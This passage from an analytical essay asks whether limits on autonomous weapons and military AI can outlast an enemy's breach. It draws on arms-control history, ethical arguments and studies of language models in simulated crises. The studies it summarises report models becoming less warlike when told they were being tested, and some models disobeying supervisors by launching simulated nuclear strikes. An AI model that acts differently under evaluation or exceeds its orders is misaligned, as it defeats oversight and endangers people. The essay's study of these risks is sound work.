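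The Soviet Union did see some value in automation. In the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, the system would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker, who would make the final decision. A country with few missiles, no submarines and a powerful enemy might judge the risk differently.

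Limits on AI that only advises would be less stable. A leader with ten minutes to decide benefits from faster warnings and analysis, and may do little more than accept the AI's recommendation. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis. There, too, the gain from AI depends on how much time human judgement takes. A general who has spent three days planning an attack on a bridge loses little by checking the target for another ten minutes.

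### Which limits could outlast a breach

The table lists five possible limits. The judgements in the last column are estimates, because no government has yet had to keep any of these limits after an enemy broke it.

| Limit | What an army gives up | Could others see a breach? | Would it outlast one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military AI | A great deal, from repairs to planning | Rarely | No |
| No software steering after the link fails | Many hits under heavy jamming | Sometimes | No |
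| No software selection of people as targets | Much under heavy jamming, less elsewhere | Sometimes | Only with good substitutes |
| No random strikes by drones that lose their link over a city | Little of military value | Often, from the pattern of hits | Possibly |
| No nuclear launch without a human decision | Little, for a state with secure forces | Hardly ever | Probably |

A ban on selecting people is the hardest to judge. An army with plenty of trained pilots, fibre-optic drones and artillery could probably keep it for some time after an enemy broke it. An army short of soldiers and losing most of its drones to jamming would be in something like Ukraine's position with mines, because it would have a task that the permitted weapons could not do and that its enemy was already doing. Such an army would probably drop the ban, or claim that the officer who launched the drone had chosen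 the targets.

The limit on random strikes is more promising because a state that suffers from a breach may not want to copy it. Programming drones to hit any building in Moscow when they lose their signal would not bring Ukraine closer to victory. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a specific rule would mainly specify what a drone must do when the link fails, such as crash on open ground or disarm itself.

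The bombing of cities in the Second World War is a reason to doubt that a weapon's low military value would stop a state from using it in retaliation. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities for years while their officers argued about what the bombing achieved. A government whose people have been burned out of their homes may want the enemy's people to suffer too, and a drone that strikes at random would serve that purpose.

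## Stigma and military habit applied to autonomous AI systems

A government that has lost civilians to enemy drones might still refuse to let its own drones choose whom to kill, if its leaders thought that allowing it would be shameful or expected other countries to think so. Campaigners have been trying to stigmatize autonomous weapons since 2012. Many governments now say they want a ban, but the armies that use these weapons show little sign of shame. When a Ukrainian adviser conceded this year that Russia was ahead, he described the gap as a technical lag for Ukraine to make up.

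### The case against letting machines kill

Several of the ten organisations that founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had worked on the campaign against mines, and Jody Williams, who had coordinated the mine campaign, helped to lead the new one. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) says that the new campaign copied the earlier one's methods by building a broad coalition, writing reports for the press and drawing arguments from the existing law of war.

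One of its arguments is that the weapons would harm people indiscriminately. In 2016 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic pointed out that a soldier often has to judge from a stranger's voice, face or movements whether that person is fighting, surrendering or a bystander. They doubted that a machine could do this reliably. The law also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, as a reasonable commander would. A programmer cannot foresee every situation in which a weapon will have to make that judgment.

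A second argument is that no one may be accountable for a crime an autonomous weapon commits. A war crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no such state of mind. The commander who launched it may not have ordered or foreseen what it did. Commanders are responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, but few would understand the software well enough to predict a particular mistake. Victims' lawsuits would often fail because the government and its contractors were immune. Defenders of the weapons reply that there is no gap in accountability, because the law already punishes people who launch an attack with criminal intent or criminal negligence.

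The argument from dignity holds that a person should not die because a program has matched a pattern in its sensor data, without anyone recognising the target as a human being. It would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* finds a weakness in the strongest form of the argument, which assumes that the robot itself does the killing. If a commander uses the robot to kill, whether this shows disrespect depends on convention, much as the proper treatment of a corpse does. Sparrow still thinks the convention is enough to justify a ban.

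Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, looks for a firmer basis. He starts from Kant's principle that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, which he takes to be the foundation of the law on conduct in war. He adds the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that a moral duty has to bind everyone, whatever their role. A civilian who demands that a soldier spare her must accept that the soldier could demand the same if they changed places. Brand argues that only beings of the same basic kind can change places in this way. In his view, a machine can never share the duty, however capable it becomes, because it is not concerned with its own death as a human is.

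Brand uses "reciprocity" to mean a standing that people have towards each other regardless of what either side does. This is almost the opposite of the reciprocity that deterred gas attacks in Europe, where a state's restraint depended on the enemy's and could be dropped once the enemy broke the ban. If Russia sent autonomous drones against Ukrainian soldiers, Ukraine would, on this view, still owe it to Russian soldiers not to do the same. Leaders who accepted Brand's argument would therefore have a reason for restraint even after the other side broke the ban.

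They may not accept it, because an artillery shell does not fear death either. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves object that arguments of this type would also rule out cruise missiles and long-range guns, and push armies back towards deadlier close combat. Brand replies that wars have become less deadly mainly because of smaller-scale fighting and better medical care. That may answer the fear of bloodier wars, but his argument would still condemn weapons that almost every army relies on. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), which Jenkins and Purves later co-wrote, suggests a narrower reason why such killing commonly feels grotesque, which is that it violates a "martial contract" between combatants.

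A weapon can become stigmatised without a conclusive argument against it. Price argues that the taboo against gas owed a good deal to accident and politics. If Sparrow is right that the objection to killer robots is largely conventional, it could still become powerful, but only if the public can recognise violations.

### Why the stigma has been slow to form

Gas blisters the skin, and mines leave people without feet. But an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one, so a photograph of a victim's body can't show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

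In 2017 Horowitz and Macdonald gave three reasons why the campaign to ban autonomous weapons would be harder to win than the campaign to ban mines. First, nobody agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Governments could ban mines first and settle the definition later, but the category of autonomous weapons was too broad for that. Second, autonomous weapons had not yet caused any known casualties, while the mine campaign had shocked governments with pictures and weekly casualty figures. Third, major armies had thought by the 1990s that they could do without mines, but they suspected that autonomous weapons might be very useful.

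The first obstacle has shrunk a little since then, because government experts now have a provisional description of the weapon. The second has changed more. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls Russia's ambassador telling him at a UN meeting in November 2017 that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The article also cites a UN report that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The campaign can now also name the three civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The third obstacle has grown, because armies now know how useful autonomy is when the enemy jams their radio links. The mine ban has also become a less encouraging model, since five members have left.

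Sceptics also argue that the weapons could spare civilians. American and British diplomats have said that identifying targets automatically can make attacks more precise. *Burden of proof in the autonomous weapons debate* describes a setting with almost no danger to civilians, in which unmanned fighters attack aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Aircrew cannot surrender except by bailing out, so everyone in an enemy aircraft is a lawful target. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* adds that critics treat reliability as a simple quantity when it is hard to measure at all.

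The air combat example is convincing by itself, but Human Rights Watch had already answered similar examples by pointing to cluster munitions. Defenders of those weapons described strikes on lone targets in an empty desert, and armies then fired the weapons into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

Russell thinks both sides have spent too long on accuracy. He worries more about small drones that identify people very well. If each one carried a few grams of explosive and needed no pilot, an attacker could release a million from a shipping container and kill, for instance, every man of fighting age in a city. Russell hoped this prospect would persuade governments that moral arguments had not, since the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because they might become cheap and widespread. When he presented this argument in Geneva in 2015, the Americans and British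 were unimpressed.

A group that included opponents of a ban later discussed a compromise that would prohibit only small anti-personnel weapons, much as the 1868 declaration prohibited only small explosive projectiles. Russell would prefer that to nothing, but he fears that it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and that most of the stigma would be lost as a result.

### Human judgement as a military habit

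Many officers say that a person should make the decision to kill. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human lives. Russell met senior officers from several countries and was struck by how seriously they took this responsibility. If this belief is settled enough, it might delay the use of autonomous weapons, as the Royal Navy's beliefs about submarines delayed unrestricted attacks in 1939.

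The comparison with autonomous weapons is not encouraging. The navy's beliefs had shaped what it bought and practised, so its submarine crews went to war untrained to sink merchant ships. The Pentagon's policy on human judgement, however, leaves the services free to buy autonomous weapons, train with them and plan for their use. An American commander who wanted them in a crisis might already have them.

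Habit is even less likely to prevent the use of autonomous systems in the armies now fighting with drones. The British submarine branch needed about seven months of war and a new admiral to change its outlook, and Russia and Ukraine have been fighting at full scale for almost five years. Some drone pilots may resist software that makes their skill unnecessary, but a commander who is short of pilots has a strong reason to want it.

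Training may do more to preserve the smaller habit of checking what a machine recommends. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Both groups tried to identify a military target in an imaginary scenario, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). The cadets' training seems to have made them more likely to use the advice sensibly, though the study cannot prove that the training was the cause.

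That result is useful for systems that advise, but it's a weak basis for a ban. A cadet who learns to use an algorithm well may become more comfortable giving it further tasks. The same study notes that the United States is using AI to speed up targeting in its war against Iran, and faster recommendations leave an officer less time to check each one.

### When a supplier refuses

Restraint may also come from companies that refuse to sell the technology. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide to kill and promised that his company would never allow it. The American company Anthropic has since made a similar refusal and faced consequences for it.

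Anthropic was willing to let the American military use its Claude models in war, but not to spy on Americans en masse or kill without human involvement (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*). The company proposed contract terms that would keep a person in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard*, 2026). The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. A contract worth $200 million collapsed, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label more often given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

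The courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal judge in California called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic retaliation, but on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The appeals court said the Pentagon had "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). One of the three judges dissented.

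Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors, according to Brandi Vincent's report for DefenseScoop (2026).

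A company can keep such a limit whatever a foreign enemy does, so its restraint could survive a defection, but the government can look for another supplier. Suppose five companies could each build the system an army wants, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. These figures are invented, and real companies may not decide independently, because they watch each other. A firm that sees a competitor lose its contracts and get blacklisted may become less willing to refuse, unless too many firms refuse together for the government to punish them all.

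A refusal by a leading AI company also matters much less for drones than for systems that plan campaigns or advise commanders. The software that picks targets over Ukraine runs on cheap computer boards, and the armies that use it don't need Anthropic's permission.

### When an AI system gives the advice

In 1945 the stigma against gas worked through leaders such as Admiral Leahy, who felt bound by Roosevelt's promise. A language model has no reputation among other states or personal legacy to protect. But it learns to produce text from patterns in human writing, including a great deal by people who find certain weapons horrifying, so it might still reproduce their restraint.

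Researchers have studied this by putting language models in charge of simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasionally a simulated accident made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

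At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 past the escalation level it had chosen. No model ever made a concession, even when losing.

Payne's games also come close to testing restraint after a defection. When one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't show exactly how often the second model used nuclear weapons too, since it could also hold steady or escalate with other weapons.

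*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports much more reassuring results on nuclear use. The researchers put 151 scenarios to eight models, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The models were also inconsistent, so a general who asked once could get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. When the researchers put the same crisis question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent the answers were a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear options.

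The design of the experiments probably explains much of the difference in nuclear use. Payne's models played for many turns against an opponent that was trying to beat them, and had to win or lose. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from a short list that always included milder options. In surveys, the American public is likewise more willing to accept a nuclear strike when it seems to be the only way to avoid a terrible loss.

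A third experiment removed the fear of retaliation, which makes it the nearest equivalent to the American position in 1945. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country against one without nuclear weapons. Launching would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory. The instructions stressed winning and did not mention civilians or morality. Five of the models launched in most runs even when their side was already certain to win.

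Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more restrained. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned a moral cost or the lives of millions, though the prompt mentioned neither. In the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cannot tell whether the moral words caused the restraint, because the model produced both together. But the result suggests that a model can learn something like a stigma from what people have written, and may apply it in one language but not another.

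Other experiments test whether models keep to the laws of war in general. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations based on wars since 1945 that raised legal problems such as human shields and protected buildings. The worst models, small ones designed to run on field equipment, broke the law in nearly 70 per cent of cases. In an earlier test, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every model attacked some civilian objects.

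### How wording changes the result

Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. In half of the trials, he added one sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day crisis game with one small model and added fewer than 50 words telling it to consider ways to de-escalate. The table compares these changes with others from the experiments above.

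| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter | An instruction to consider de-escalation | Average escalation score fell from 6.4 to 2.8, and nuclear actions to zero |
| Chupilkin | A sentence saying that this was a test | Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 |
| Touchent | An instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English | Claude Sonnet's launches when already winning fell from 93 to 37 per cent |
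| Jensen and colleagues | Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike | DeepSeek's choice of nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points |
| Payne | Scenarios with a deadline | GPT-5.2's tactical nuclear use rose from 17 to 100 per cent of games |

As reciprocity would predict, AI models playing strategic games went to war more often when they knew when the game would end. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 games with four models. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When the models knew that the game would stop after ten rounds, every game ended in war, presumably because nobody could retaliate after the last round. Letting the models communicate reduced the share to 42.5 per cent.

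### Restraint that does not depend on the enemy

The effect of a few words suggests a way to maintain restraint after the other side defects. Developers could train a system never to recommend a particular weapon, even if an enemy uses it first, or write that rule into its standing instructions. Marshall's position changed as American casualties rose, and Ukraine's changed when Russia invaded. A program does not have comrades to avenge or elections to win, and every copy could carry the same rule.

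Some limits did hold under pressure in Payne's games. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened all-out nuclear war in most of its games but never started one, even when it was losing and facing a deadline. GPT-5.2 tried to keep its nuclear strikes away from cities and never deliberately chose the highest level of violence. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's limits came from training in which people rated its answers, but he could not check this from outside the company.

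The owner of a written rule can rewrite it. A state that has destroyed its mines needs factories and months of work to replace them, while a state whose AI adviser refuses to propose using gas may need only new instructions. In the first section's inequality, *C*, the cost of changing equipment and doctrine, would be close to zero. Training is harder to undo than an instruction, especially if an outside company controls it, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may put pressure on a company that insists on its limits. AI systems also don't always follow their rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes tests of twelve models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

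A system that behaves well in a test may also behave worse in use. All 20 of Chupilkin's models became less warlike when they were told they were being tested, so a government could approve a system based on answers it would not give in a real crisis. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models when they were not told about the test, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when they were. Tests could also make a system look more warlike than it would be in use, since Payne's and Touchent's models may have treated nuclear war as a move in a game. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and an army would add its own data and instructions, so it would have to test the system it meant to use.

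An enemy might also exploit a fixed rule. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was consistently restrained, its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. But GPT-5.2 held back with almost everything, and a rule against one weapon leaves the others available. In 1939, for example, British submarines spared merchant ships but still torpedoed cruisers without warning. How much an enemy gains from knowing the rule depends on how much the banned weapon adds to the permitted ones. A system's refusal to propose expanding bullets gives an enemy almost no advantage, but refusing to let drones pick targets under heavy jamming could lose its side a battle.

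Governments could make the rule harder to change, for example by requiring agreement from several officials and a waiting period before new instructions take effect. They could repeal that procedure too, but even a delay can be enough if the war ends first. At the end of May 1945, Marshall proposed using gas. Japan surrendered in mid-August, so a three-month wait would have outlasted the war.
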